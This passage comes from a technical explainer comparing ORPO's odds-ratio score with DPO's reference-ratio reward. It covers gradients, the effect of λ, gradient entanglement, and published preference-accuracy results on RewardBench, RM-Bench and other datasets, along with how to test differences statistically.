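For the same policy, DPO's reference-ratio reward ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of 20β, but the odds-ratio score ranks it incorrectly, with a log odds ratio of about −0.20. Training has moved the probabilities of both responses in the right direction, but not far enough to overcome the rejected response's initial advantage under the reference model.

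When the two responses are equally long, the two scores rank them differently only if the reference model gives one response a higher probability and training has shifted the policy towards the other by less than that initial gap. How often the scores disagree therefore depends on the size of the initial gaps relative to the changes that training makes.

DPO and ORPO can also disagree when responses differ in length, because DPO sums over tokens and ORPO averages. This difference is unrelated to the reference model. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes training with a version of DPO that averages the log ratio over each response's tokens, with β set to 5. For a 50-token response, this gives the same reward as ordinary DPO with β at 0.1. For a 200-token response, the equivalent β is 0.025. Averaging can also change the ranking. If a 400-token chosen response has gained 10 in total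 log probability and a 100-token rejected response has gained 6, the chosen response ranks higher by sum, but the rejected one ranks higher by average, with 0.06 per token against 0.025.

Because the score averages log-likelihood over tokens, leaving out the reference model gives the same ranking as using a uniform one. A uniform model would give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the probability 1/V, so every response would have the same average log-likelihood, −log V, and subtracting it would not change how responses compare. This is why Gorbatovski and colleagues say that one can treat SimPO as having a uniform reference. The odds-ratio score orders responses the same way as SimPO's reward, so it also ranks them as length-normalised DPO would with a uniform reference model.

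Zhao and colleagues interpret SimPO's γ as a hypothetical good policy that favours the chosen response by the same amount in every pair, and Richardson and colleagues also rewrite it as a hand-made reference model. Such a model can't help rank a new pair, because defining it requires knowing which response was chosen. It also can't always exist. If it favours response a over b by γ and b over c by γ, it must favour a over c by 2γ, so no such model exists for a dataset that also contains the pair a and c. ORPO's original loss has no γ, so this interpretation doesn't apply to it.

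The argument for using a reference model is that it corrects for how predictable the text is. Suppose a correct answer contains a long Welsh place name, which lowers the answer's total log probability under the policy by 30. Over 200 tokens, this reduces ℓ by 0.15, as much as the gap in the table above. The reference model would probably assign the name a similarly low probability, so the effect largely cancels in DPO's reward. It doesn't cancel in the odds-ratio score, so the answer ranks lower because it includes a specific name.

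The subtraction also removes useful information. If the reference model gives a correct answer a log probability of −200 and an equally long wrong answer −260, and training changes neither, DPO's margin is zero, while the odds-ratio score ranks the pair correctly. DPO's margin also depends heavily on the choice of reference model. In the reversal example, a reference that gave the chosen response −290 instead of −300 would halve the margin, even though the policy is unchanged. Raheja and Pochhi caution that the reward is poorly calibrated for responses that are very unlikely under the reference model.

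Meng and colleagues argue that a policy-only score matches how the model generates text, which doesn't involve the reference model. In the reversal example, the policy is exp(30), or about ten trillion, times more likely to generate the rejected response than the chosen one, even though DPO's margin is positive. Meng and colleagues found that such conflicts between reward and likelihood are common in models trained with DPO.

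But the match is only approximate, as they acknowledge. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the best ones, commonly ranks candidates by average log-likelihood, whereas ordinary sampling draws each response according to its total probability. If pair A's chosen response has 300 tokens and its rejected response 100, the odds-ratio score favours the chosen one, yet the model is exp(50) times more likely to sample the rejected one. Even when the responses are equally long, the model will almost never produce either one word for word. What users see depends on the combined probability of many similar responses, and the score for one written example is only weak evidence of that.

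## How ORPO training changes the score

ORPO training is meant to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected response's. This can happen if the chosen response becomes more likely, the rejected one becomes less likely, or both likelihoods rise or fall at different rates. The outcome depends partly on λ and partly on how similarly the model represents the two responses.

### The gradient of the penalty

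The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, records how fast it changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), and the slope of s with respect to ℓ is 1/(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

∇L_OR = −σ(s_l − s_w) · [ ∇ℓ_w / (1 − p_w) − ∇ℓ_l / (1 − p_l) ]

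The factor σ(s_l − s_w) is close to 0 when the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin and close to 1 when it ranks the pair badly wrong. The two fractions push the chosen response's likelihood up and the rejected response's down. For the worked pairs from the earlier sections, the numbers are:

| | Pair A | Pair A, labels swapped | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(s_l − s_w) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
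| Penalty's upward push on ℓ_w | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| Penalty's downward push on ℓ_l | 0.43 | 1.84 | 0.38 |
| Total upward push on ℓ_w, with SFT and λ = 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Total downward push on ℓ_l, with λ = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The penalty always pushes harder on the more predictable response. In pair A it acts mostly on the chosen response, but when the labels are swapped, so that the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, it acts mostly on the rejected one. In pair B both likelihoods are low, so 1/(1 − p) is close to 1 and the two pushes are almost equal, as they always are in DPO.

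The SFT loss adds 1 to the upward push on the chosen response and doesn't change the downward push on the rejected one. When λ is 0.1, the upward push is about 25 times the downward push in pair A and six times even in the misranked pair, so training is still mostly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The factor 1 − p in the denominator of this gradient amplifies it when the likelihood is high, as Hong and colleagues write in the version of the original paper published at the EMNLP conference. Their preprint mistakenly has "low". The preprint's appendix also drops a minus sign from the derivative of log(1 − p), which the conference version restores. Both versions omit the minus sign in front of the whole gradient, so gradient descent using the printed formula would make the chosen response less likely. Software computes the gradient automatically from the loss, so the error matters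 only to people who work from the formula.

Hong and colleagues also argue that the amplification speeds up adaptation to the chosen responses as their likelihood increases. That is true of 1/(1 − p_w) taken alone, but σ(s_l − s_w) shrinks at the same time. Multiplying the two gives the penalty's full push on the chosen response:

p_l / [p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)]

When p_l is below one half, this expression falls as p_w rises. For example, if p_w rises from 0.607 to 0.9 while the likelihood of pair A's rejected response stays fixed, the push drops from 0.70 to 0.61. The claimed acceleration occurs only when the rejected response has a per-token likelihood above one half, which is unusual in ordinary prose.

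In a one-token response, raising the token's logit (the model's output for that token before the softmax) raises its log probability at a rate of 1 − p, which shrinks as the token becomes nearly certain. The amplification, which divides by 1 − p, cancels this shrinkage exactly, so the log odds keep rising at a rate of 1. For longer responses the rate is at most 1. Even a weight of 100, on a response with p = 0.99, therefore does not push the rate above 1.

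### The likelihood term inside the penalty

Written out, the identity by which Gorbatovski and colleagues relate ORPO's penalty to ASFT's is

L_OR = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log[ p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) ]

The first term, −ℓ_w, is the SFT loss on the chosen response, so ORPO includes that loss twice, once in full and once inside the penalty with weight λ. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the full-weight SFT term may be redundant, and they test ORPO without it after a separate SFT stage.

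But the third term works against the first. In pair A, the first term pushes ℓ_w up with a weight of 1 and the third pushes it down with a weight of 0.30, which leaves the 0.70 in the table. In pair B, the third term subtracts 0.61. As the rejected response becomes very unlikely, the third term approaches log p_w and cancels the first almost completely. So although the penalty contains a likelihood term, it does not reliably keep the chosen response likely, because it is close to zero whenever p_l is much smaller than p_w, even if p_w is also small. At that point in one-stage ORPO, only the separate SFT loss still pushes the chosen response up.

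### What happened to the likelihoods in training

To see whether the penalty works as intended, Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with λ = 1 and plotted the log odds ratio over about 8,000 steps. The ratio rose throughout, and the rejected responses became less likely. In the pilot study, which used SFT alone on the same model and dataset, both chosen and rejected responses had become more likely.

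The log probability of the chosen responses is plotted from about −2.5 to −2.2 for the pilot and from −1.8 to −0.9 for the ORPO run. These ranges do not overlap, although Hong and colleagues describe the values as "on par". The trends may well match, but something else about the runs or the measurement must have differed, so the pilot is a poor control for the effect of the penalty. The values also come from training batches, so part of the increase could be memorisation if the model had already seen some of those pairs on an earlier pass through the data.

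A second experiment varied λ. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback at three settings and followed the average log probabilities for about 4,000 steps:

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More likely | Not less likely, and close to the chosen ones throughout |
| 0.5 | More likely | Less likely |
| 1.0 | Less likely | Less likely, by a larger amount |

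Only the middle setting of λ made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as one might naively expect from preference training. At λ = 1, the margin grew, but both responses became less likely. At λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues chose for their main Mistral models, the penalty did not reduce the likelihood of the rejected responses. This is consistent with the gradient, where the SFT term is much stronger at that setting.

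λ does not determine the direction by itself. At the same λ of 1, the chosen responses became more likely in OPT-350M, if Hong and colleagues' description of the trend is right, and less likely in Mistral. The two experiments used different models and different data, so it is impossible to tell which of these made the difference.

Hong and colleagues then compared the models trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with answers graded by GPT-4. The λ = 1.0 model did worse on extraction, maths and reasoning, where answers are usually right or wrong, and better on STEM, humanities and roleplay, where they are more open-ended. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the pattern across categories is more informative than the result in any one.

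Their explanation is that a large λ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses in the training data. That is hard to reconcile with their own traces, in which λ = 1 made the chosen responses *less* likely. Alternatively, making rejected responses less likely may also make text that correct answers need less likely. A rejected solution to a maths problem may contain mostly valid steps and one mistake, but the penalty lowers the average log-probability over all of its tokens. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

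A later result also casts doubt on λ = 0.1 as a default. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with one-stage ORPO on UltraFeedback and tried λ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. λ = 1 gave the best models, especially after two passes through the data. However, the study judged models by the quality of their generated text, so it does not show which λ gives the most accurate score. Hong and colleagues' traces do not show this either, because an average margin can grow when the model pulls easy pairs further apart while misranked pairs stay misranked.

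### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The same parameters produce both responses, so a training step that lowers one response's likelihood usually changes the other's too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, and derive conditions under which a step moves both likelihoods in the same direction. Their table of losses does not include ORPO, but ORPO's condition follows from their general one with a little algebra.

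Write g_w and g_l for the gradients ∇ℓ_w and ∇ℓ_l, and c_w and c_l for the total pushes on the two responses:

c_w = 1 + λσ(s_l − s_w)/(1 − p_w)

c_l = λσ(s_l − s_w)/(1 − p_l)

A small step of size η on this one pair then changes the average log-likelihoods by approximately

Δℓ_w ≈ η( c_w‖g_w‖² − c_l⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

Δℓ_l ≈ η( c_w⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − c_l‖g_l‖² )

Here ‖g‖ is the size of a gradient, and ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. It follows that

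- the chosen response becomes more likely only if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is less than (c_w/c_l)‖g_w‖², and
- the rejected response becomes less likely only if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is less than (c_l/c_w)‖g_l‖².

In DPO both ratios are 1. In ORPO the SFT loss makes c_w larger, so the first condition is easier to satisfy and the second is harder. For pair A with λ = 0.1, c_l/c_w is 0.04. If the two gradients are equally large, a cosine similarity (their inner product divided by the product of their sizes) above that threshold makes the rejected response more likely. The threshold rises to 0.26 with λ = 1, and to 0.86 if the model also ranks the pair in the wrong order.

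A made-up example shows how λ can change the direction. Take pair A with its labels swapped, and suppose that the rejected response's gradient is twice as large as the chosen one's and that their cosine similarity is 0.8. Setting ‖g_w‖ to 1, the changes per unit of step size are:

| λ | Change in ℓ_w | Change in ℓ_l | Change in ℓ_w − ℓ_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.82 | +1.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −1.17 | +1.27 |
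| 1.0 | −0.80 | −3.94 | +3.14 |

As in the Mistral experiment, neither response becomes less likely at λ = 0.1, their likelihoods move apart at 0.5, and both become less likely at 1.0. Entanglement could therefore have caused the Mistral results with only λ changing. This example doesn't prove that it did, because the gradient sizes and the similarity are invented, and real training averages over many pairs at every step.

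The first row also shows a difference from DPO. Yuan and colleagues show that a small DPO step can't shrink the margin of the pair it trains on. A small step on ORPO's penalty alone can't shrink ORPO's own margin either, but a step on the full ORPO loss can. The SFT loss can raise the score of a rejected response faster than that of the chosen one when the two are similar, and if λ is small, the penalty is too weak to prevent this. Training on a misranked pair can then make its margin even more negative.

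Yuan and colleagues observed the effect in several methods by training Mistral 7B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. With DPO, both the chosen and the rejected summaries became less likely. With SimPO, which has no SFT term, the per-token averages for both also fell. With CPO, which adds a likelihood term for the chosen response as ORPO does, the chosen summaries consistently became more likely. ORPO should behave more like CPO, though Hong and colleagues' Mistral run at λ = 1 shows that the extra term doesn't guarantee that chosen responses become more likely.

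Yuan and colleagues attribute the similarity between the two gradients to the tokens that the responses share. They trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets, and varied only the wording of the answers. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the correct one became less likely, and with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement" its probability fell further. Token by token, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were strongly aligned, some with a cosine similarity close to 1.

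The theory does not fully fit even this small experiment. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that in the runs with longer answers, the chosen response became less likely even though the condition for it to become more likely was met. They suspect that the approximation, which is accurate only for very small steps, was too loose. The condition is better used to explain why the likelihoods of similar responses rise or fall together than to predict which way they will move in a particular run.

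A growing odds-ratio margin is not evidence that the model has become more likely to give the chosen response, because both likelihoods can fall without harming the ranking. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the preference pair doesn't show whether those are any good. Plotting ℓ_w and ℓ_l separately next to the log odds ratio shows whether each is rising or falling. Dividing TRL's `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` by beta gives these two values.

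### Does the odds ratio work better than the probability ratio?

ORPO's penalty uses the odds ratio rather than the plain probability ratio p_w/p_l. Hong and colleagues argue that the probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too strongly when combined with SFT, because the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text in the data. They support this with the simulation described in the previous section and a training run.

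When likelihoods are drawn uniformly, as in the simulation, the log probability ratio has a variance of 2 and the log odds ratio has a variance of about 6.58 (2π²/3). Hong and colleagues infer from the narrower spread that training with the probability ratio has to lower the rejected response's likelihood further for the same reduction in the loss. For example, if the chosen response stays at ℓ = −0.5 and training has to reach a margin of 1 by lowering the rejected response alone, the rejected response has to fall to −1.5 with the probability ratio but only to −1.02 with the odds ratio.

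The difference in variance is mostly a matter of scale. Multiplying the log probability ratio by β = 1.81 gives it the same variance as the log odds ratio, 6.58. Hong and colleagues plotted the log probability ratio only at β = 0.2 and 1.0, and the lower value makes its distribution even narrower. SimPO's β is this kind of multiplier, so users of a method based on the probability ratio can choose the spread. But β cannot reproduce the way the odds ratio stretches margins more for predictable text than for unpredictable text.

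That stretching is weak for ordinary prose, as the previous section explained. If the random numbers were drawn from between 0.05 and 0.2, the log odds ratio's standard deviation would be only about 13% larger than the log probability ratio's, compared with 81% in the original simulation. Mistral's likelihoods in the λ experiment were higher, on a plot that runs from −2.5 to −1.0. The slope of s rises from 1.09 to 1.58 over that range, so the choice of ratio matters somewhat more there.

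The gradient also shows that the odds ratio is not always the milder choice. For pair A, the probability ratio with β = 1 pushes the rejected response down with a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the odds ratio. With the labels swapped, the weights are 0.62 and 1.84. The odds ratio therefore pushes harder at first, especially on misranked pairs, and eases off sooner as the two responses separate. If the per-token likelihood of pair A's chosen response stays fixed, the odds ratio pushes more gently than the probability ratio once the rejected response's per-token likelihood falls below about 0.32.

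Hong and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback with each ratio, keeping the other hyperparameters the same. With the probability ratio, the rejected responses' log probabilities quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to a typical token probability of less than 2%. With the odds ratio, they reached that level only after the model had begun to overfit. This is better evidence than the simulation because it uses a real model and real text, and it agrees with the prediction that the odds ratio suppresses rejected responses less in the long run.

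Identical hyperparameters do not make the comparison fair, though, because the two penalties differ in strength at the same λ. With a smaller λ or a different β, the probability ratio might have produced a similar trace. The appendix that describes the run reports only log probabilities, not preference accuracy or text quality, so it doesn't show that the lower likelihoods did any harm.

In a later comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the learning rate and β for both ORPO's penalty and SimPO, which uses the probability ratio, applying each after a separate SFT stage. Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, and a GPT-4 model compared its summaries with reference summaries. Llama's summaries won 90.2% of comparisons after ORPO training and 91.6% after SimPO training, a gap that could easily be chance with 500 comparisons each. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama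 3.1 8B scored 20.9% with ORPO and 21.5% with SimPO, with margins of error of around two percentage points.

These results are no evidence that the odds ratio is better once both methods are tuned. They do not directly contradict Hong and colleagues, because these models had already been through SFT, while Hong and colleagues' argument is about combining preference training with SFT in a single stage. SimPO's loss also subtracts a target margin, so the ratio was not the only difference between the two methods. A cleaner test would train both penalties in one stage, tune λ and β for each, and compare their preference accuracy on pairs left out of training.

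### Less varied answers to the same prompt

ORPO training may also make a model's answers to a given prompt more alike. Hong and colleagues took 160 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user instructions, and sampled several answers to each from Phi-2 and Llama-2 models trained with ORPO and with SFT followed by DPO. They converted each answer into a vector with Google's Gemini-Pro and calculated the average cosine similarity between answers, so a higher number means less variety:

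| Model | Answers to the same prompt | Answers to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT and DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2, SFT and DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

The ORPO models repeated themselves more when given the same prompt, and their answers to different prompts differed more. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and produces answers more specific to the instruction. The first effect is clear for Phi-2 and slight for Llama-2. (The printed formula for the similarity can't give a value above 0.25, so the table must come from an ordinary average.)

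The DPO models are a weak baseline. Hong and colleagues report that they could not evaluate the outputs of their Llama-2 model trained with DPO, and that the Phi-2 version won under 1% of its comparisons in AlpacaEval 2.0. Poor answers may vary, or resemble each other across prompts, for reasons unrelated to the preference loss. The comparison also lacks a model trained with SFT alone. SFT accounts for most of the gradient at the λ values they used for these models, so it could have caused much of the narrowing.

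If ORPO concentrates probability on fewer ways of answering, the score becomes more sensitive to wording. An equally good answer in a different style would have a lower average log-likelihood and therefore a lower score. This would matter most for responses written by people or other models, since they are less likely to resemble the trained model's own.

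## Measuring preference accuracy against reference-based rewards

If we train one model with ORPO and another with DPO, then count how many held-out pairs each ranks correctly by its own score, the result depends on both the models' weights and the scoring formulas. If the DPO model ranks more pairs correctly, the reason might be the reference model in its score, or DPO might have trained a better policy.

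### Separating the model from the score

A fair test starts from one base model, trains it in three ways on the same data, and applies every score to every resulting model:

| Trained with | Average log-likelihood | Summed log-likelihood | Reference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | What imitation alone teaches about preferences | The same, without the correction for length | What SFT changed in the base model |
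| DPO | How DPO's policy ranks without its reference | The same, without the correction for length | DPO's own reward |
| ORPO | ORPO's own ranking | The same, without the correction for length | Whether a baseline improves ORPO's ranking |

The average log-likelihood, ℓ, can replace the odds-ratio score because both rank responses in the same order. The weights are the same within a row, so differences there come from the score, while differences within the first two columns come from training.

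DPO's reward sums log-probabilities over tokens, while ℓ averages them, so comparing the two changes the treatment of length as well as the reference. Comparing the summed log-ratio with the summed log-likelihood isolates the effect of the reference, as does comparing the log-ratio per token with ℓ. For 2,000 pairs, scoring both responses under the base, SFT, DPO and ORPO models takes 16,000 forward passes, and both comparisons can then be computed from the saved sums and token counts.

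The test pairs have to be new to all three models, so the data should be split by prompt. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and splitting by pair could put two of them in the training set and the other two in the test set. The models should also train on similar amounts of data. SFT followed by DPO uses the chosen responses at least twice, while one-stage ORPO may use them only once. Each method needs to be tuned separately on a third set of pairs.

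Preference accuracy also needs a rule for ties, because every reference-ratio reward is zero at the start of DPO training. Counting ties as correct would give the untrained model 100%, and counting them as incorrect would give it 0%. Counting each tie as half correct gives 50%, which is the sensible result.

### Which reference to give an ORPO model

ORPO trains without a reference model, so one has to be chosen afterward to calculate a reference ratio. One candidate is the base model where training started. The ratio then measures everything that training changed, including the switch from continuing text to answering questions. Much of the effect of that switch should cancel when the two responses in a pair are compared, because both are answers. But the ratio still mixes preference with imitation, because a response may have gained probability only by resembling the chosen responses in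 style.

The other candidate for the reference is a separate SFT model, trained from the same base on the same chosen responses. Because both models learn from the same text, the ratio of their probabilities reflects what the odds-ratio penalty added, apart from random differences between the two training runs. If this ratio ranked pairs well and ORPO's own score ranked them badly, the penalty would be working, but too weakly to correct ORPO's own ranking. A user could keep the SFT model just for scoring, but would then have to run two models again.

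Some researchers start ORPO from an SFT checkpoint instead of a base model. That checkpoint is then the natural reference, and the ratio measures the change from all of the ORPO training, including its SFT loss.

Scoring responses with the wrong reference model can be less accurate than using no reference. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The accuracy of DPO models fell to about chance when they were scored against a similar but wrong base model. For an ORPO model, another model of the same size and family might be wrong in this sense, though its own base is not.

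### How large a difference has to be

An accuracy measured on a sample of pairs is an estimate. If n independent pairs give an accuracy a, the 95% interval is about

a ± 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 2,000 pairs and a measured accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is ±2.1 points, so the true accuracy plausibly lies between 57.9% and 62.1%. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 9,200 pairs.

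Comparing two scores on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because both scores get many of the same pairs right and many of the same pairs wrong. Suppose 2,000 pairs give these results:

| | Score B correct | Score B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score A correct | 1,000 | 200 |
| Score A wrong | 150 | 650 |

Score A is 60% accurate and score B 57.5%. Only the 350 discordant pairs, on which exactly one score is correct, can tell them apart. If the scores were equally accurate, these pairs should split about evenly, and the standard deviation of the difference would be √350, or 18.7. The test statistic is therefore

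z = (200 − 150) / √(200 + 150) = 2.67

By McNemar's test, which accounts for both accuracies being measured on the same examples, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Treating the accuracies as if they came from separate samples gives a z of 1.6, which is too small to show a difference.

The same 2.5-point gap can also be much weaker evidence. If only score A were correct on 600 pairs and only score B on 550, z would be 1.5. A published table that gives only the two accuracies therefore doesn't contain enough information for this test, and readers have to use the cruder comparison of separate samples.

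These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, resampling whole prompts at random gives a more reliable interval. The formulas also don't account for variation between training runs. Another run of ORPO with a different random seed could change accuracy by more than the interval indicates, so a claim about the method needs several runs.

### DPO models with and without their reference

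RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts in its four main sections, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Lambert and colleagues picked pairs with a definite reason to prefer one response, such as a bug in the code or an incorrect fact. They scored DPO models with the usual reference ratio and then with the policy alone. The table lists 14 models, although the caption mentions ten.

All 14 did worse without the reference. Average accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 82.2% with it and from 59.6% to 66.8% without it. The smallest drop was 4.5 points and the largest 18.0. Even the smallest is more than sampling error would explain, since that is roughly three points for a difference between two such averages. But the sections of the benchmark behaved very differently (the averages below are calculated from the published figures):

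| Section | Average change without the reference | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Chat Hard (subtle or trick differences) | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety (when to refuse) | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 |

The losses come almost entirely from Chat Hard and Safety. In Reasoning, 11 of the 14 models improved. Many Reasoning pairs set correct code against buggy code, often with a difference of only one or two tokens. A plausible explanation, which Lambert and colleagues did not test, is that a bug may be improbable under both the policy and the reference, so subtracting the reference removes a useful clue.

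Without the reference, three Qwen chat models gained 25 to 36 points on Chat and the other 11 models all lost accuracy, so the Chat average combines opposite results. Qwen's developers had not said clearly which reference they used in training, so the benchmark may have paired these models with the wrong one. Mixtral's documentation was also unclear about the reference, but Mixtral had the largest overall drop.

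Lambert and colleagues define the reference-free score as the policy's probability of the response, and mention normalising it by length only as an option. The figures therefore probably use summed log-probabilities, which favour short responses. Length seems an unlikely cause of the drops, because the benchmark's chosen responses are, by design, similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, so summing should help the chosen response more often than it hurts it.

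*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a harder benchmark, gives a second comparison. GPT-4o wrote most of its responses, both chosen and rejected, so a reward model can't succeed just by detecting which response came from a stronger model. Some rejected responses differ from the chosen ones by a single wrong fact. Each response comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and the benchmark compares every chosen version with every rejected version, giving nine comparisons for each of its 1,327 prompts.

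Liu and colleagues took models from the Tulu 2.5 series, which its developers had trained on four preference datasets. For each dataset there was a DPO model and a sequence classifier, which is a language model that outputs a single reward instead of text. The reference for the DPO models was Tulu-2-13B. Average accuracy on RM-Bench was:

| Training data | DPO, no reference | Sequence classifier | DPO with reference |
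|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

Removing the reference model lowered accuracy by 6.3 to 14.2 points, and two of the four models fell below 50%. If each prompt is treated as one observation, the interval is at most about ±3.1 points for each figure and about ±4.4 points for the difference between two independent figures. The effect of the reference is therefore larger than sampling error on all four datasets. DPO's lead of 2.0 to 5.3 points over the classifiers is less certain on any one dataset, although DPO leads on all four.

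Part of the gap in the table may come from response length. Liu and colleagues set the missing reference's probability to 1, so the score is the policy's summed log-likelihood. In the chat section, concise responses average 40 tokens and detailed ones at least 350, so the sum will nearly always rank the concise response higher. Six of the nine comparisons are between different styles, and the chosen response is the shorter one in half of those, so the sum gets about half of the six right regardless of content. The problem should be smaller for maths and code, where responses vary less in length. ORPO at least partly corrects for length by averaging log-likelihood over tokens.

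A reference-ratio reward that does well on these benchmarks may still do poorly on ordinary preference data. Lambert and colleagues also tested models on older human preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and summary comparisons. Even with its reference model, the 7B version of Tulu 2 trained with DPO averaged only 47.7% accuracy on these datasets, while five leading classifiers of similar size scored between 71.7% and 75.3%.

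### How well likelihood alone ranks responses

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures how often a model gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one, without using a reference model. The researchers tested open models on random samples of 1,000 examples from each dataset, scoring responses by both the average and the sum of their token log-likelihoods. Most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

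For two model families, their results include versions before and after DPO. These are the accuracies using average log-likelihood, and so also using the odds-ratio score:

| Test pairs | Zephyr 7B, SFT | Zephyr 7B, DPO | Tulu 2 7B, SFT | Tulu 2 7B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 43.9% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
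| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | 57.6% | 56.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 94.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

DPO never changed accuracy by more than 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 pairs. The choice of test pairs mattered far more, so an accuracy figure means little without the name of the dataset. The same scores were no better than guessing on HH-RLHF but about 94% accurate on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J, a collection of machine-written responses. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 81.5% on that dataset.

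Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for some older test sets, including Anthropic's, at 60–70% because annotators often disagree. With that ceiling, 58% would be respectable, but 51% would still be poor.

Sums did worse than averages on every dataset in the table. On the HH-RLHF test set, all 14 listed models scored between 45.5% and 46.7% with sums. On the training set of Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments, they scored between 35.1% and 35.9%. GPT-2 is a much weaker language model than modern 7B models, so such similar scores suggest that the sums were mostly measuring length. Averaging raised accuracy on the Reddit comments by more than 20 points.

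The UltraFeedback figures, 2.1% to 3.5% with averages, measure how often the model put all four responses to a prompt in exactly the right order. Random guessing would do this about 4% of the time. The StackExchange results also require the exact order when a question has more than two answers, so neither set of figures is comparable to the pair accuracies in the table.

The researchers also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses, but ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. This suggests that SFT mostly doesn't teach a model to rank pairs, a question Hong and colleagues' pilot study left open.

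### Why DPO leaves many pairs in the wrong order

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* explains the low accuracies of DPO models partly by their starting point. For a given pair, let c be the reference model's log probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one, so that c is positive when the reference has the pair in the wrong order. The policy ranks the pair correctly by summed log-likelihood only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most

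−log σ(βc)

DPO's loss starts at 0.693 for every pair. With β at 0.1, the policy begins to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one when the loss falls to 0.313 for a pair with c = 10, and to 0.0067 for a pair with c = 50. In the reversal example from an earlier section, c was 50 and DPO's margin was 20β, which gives a loss of 0.127. That is more than 80% below the starting loss, but the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

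To see how often this happens, the researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly when the validation loss was lowest. Further training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting. DPO mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly.

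The hardest pairs to correct were also much longer than the easy ones. One would expect this from sums, since even a small difference per token adds up to a large c over hundreds of tokens.

ORPO's penalty avoids this obstacle because it falls below 0.693 exactly when the chosen response has the higher score, wherever the model started. In the reversal example, the log odds ratio of −0.20 gives a penalty of 0.80, so ORPO would still treat the pair as misranked. Training may still fail to correct the ranking, for the reasons given in the previous section.

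One experiment comes closest to testing ranking accuracy without a reference model. Researchers multiplied the reference term in DPO's loss by a factor between 0 and 2, and trained a Pythia 2.8B model for each of nine values. As models moved further from their starting weights, ranking accuracy kept rising, even after the quality of generated text began to fall. A factor of 0 removes the reference, but the result is not an ORPO model because the loss still compares sums of token log-probabilities and has no SFT term.

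### How accurate a perfectly trained model would be

Low accuracy might be unavoidable if the objective itself keeps the policy close to a poor reference. To check this, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* calculates an idealised accuracy, which is the accuracy of a policy that minimises DPO's loss perfectly and knows the true share of people who prefer each response. If that share is α for the chosen response, the ideal policy satisfies

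π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

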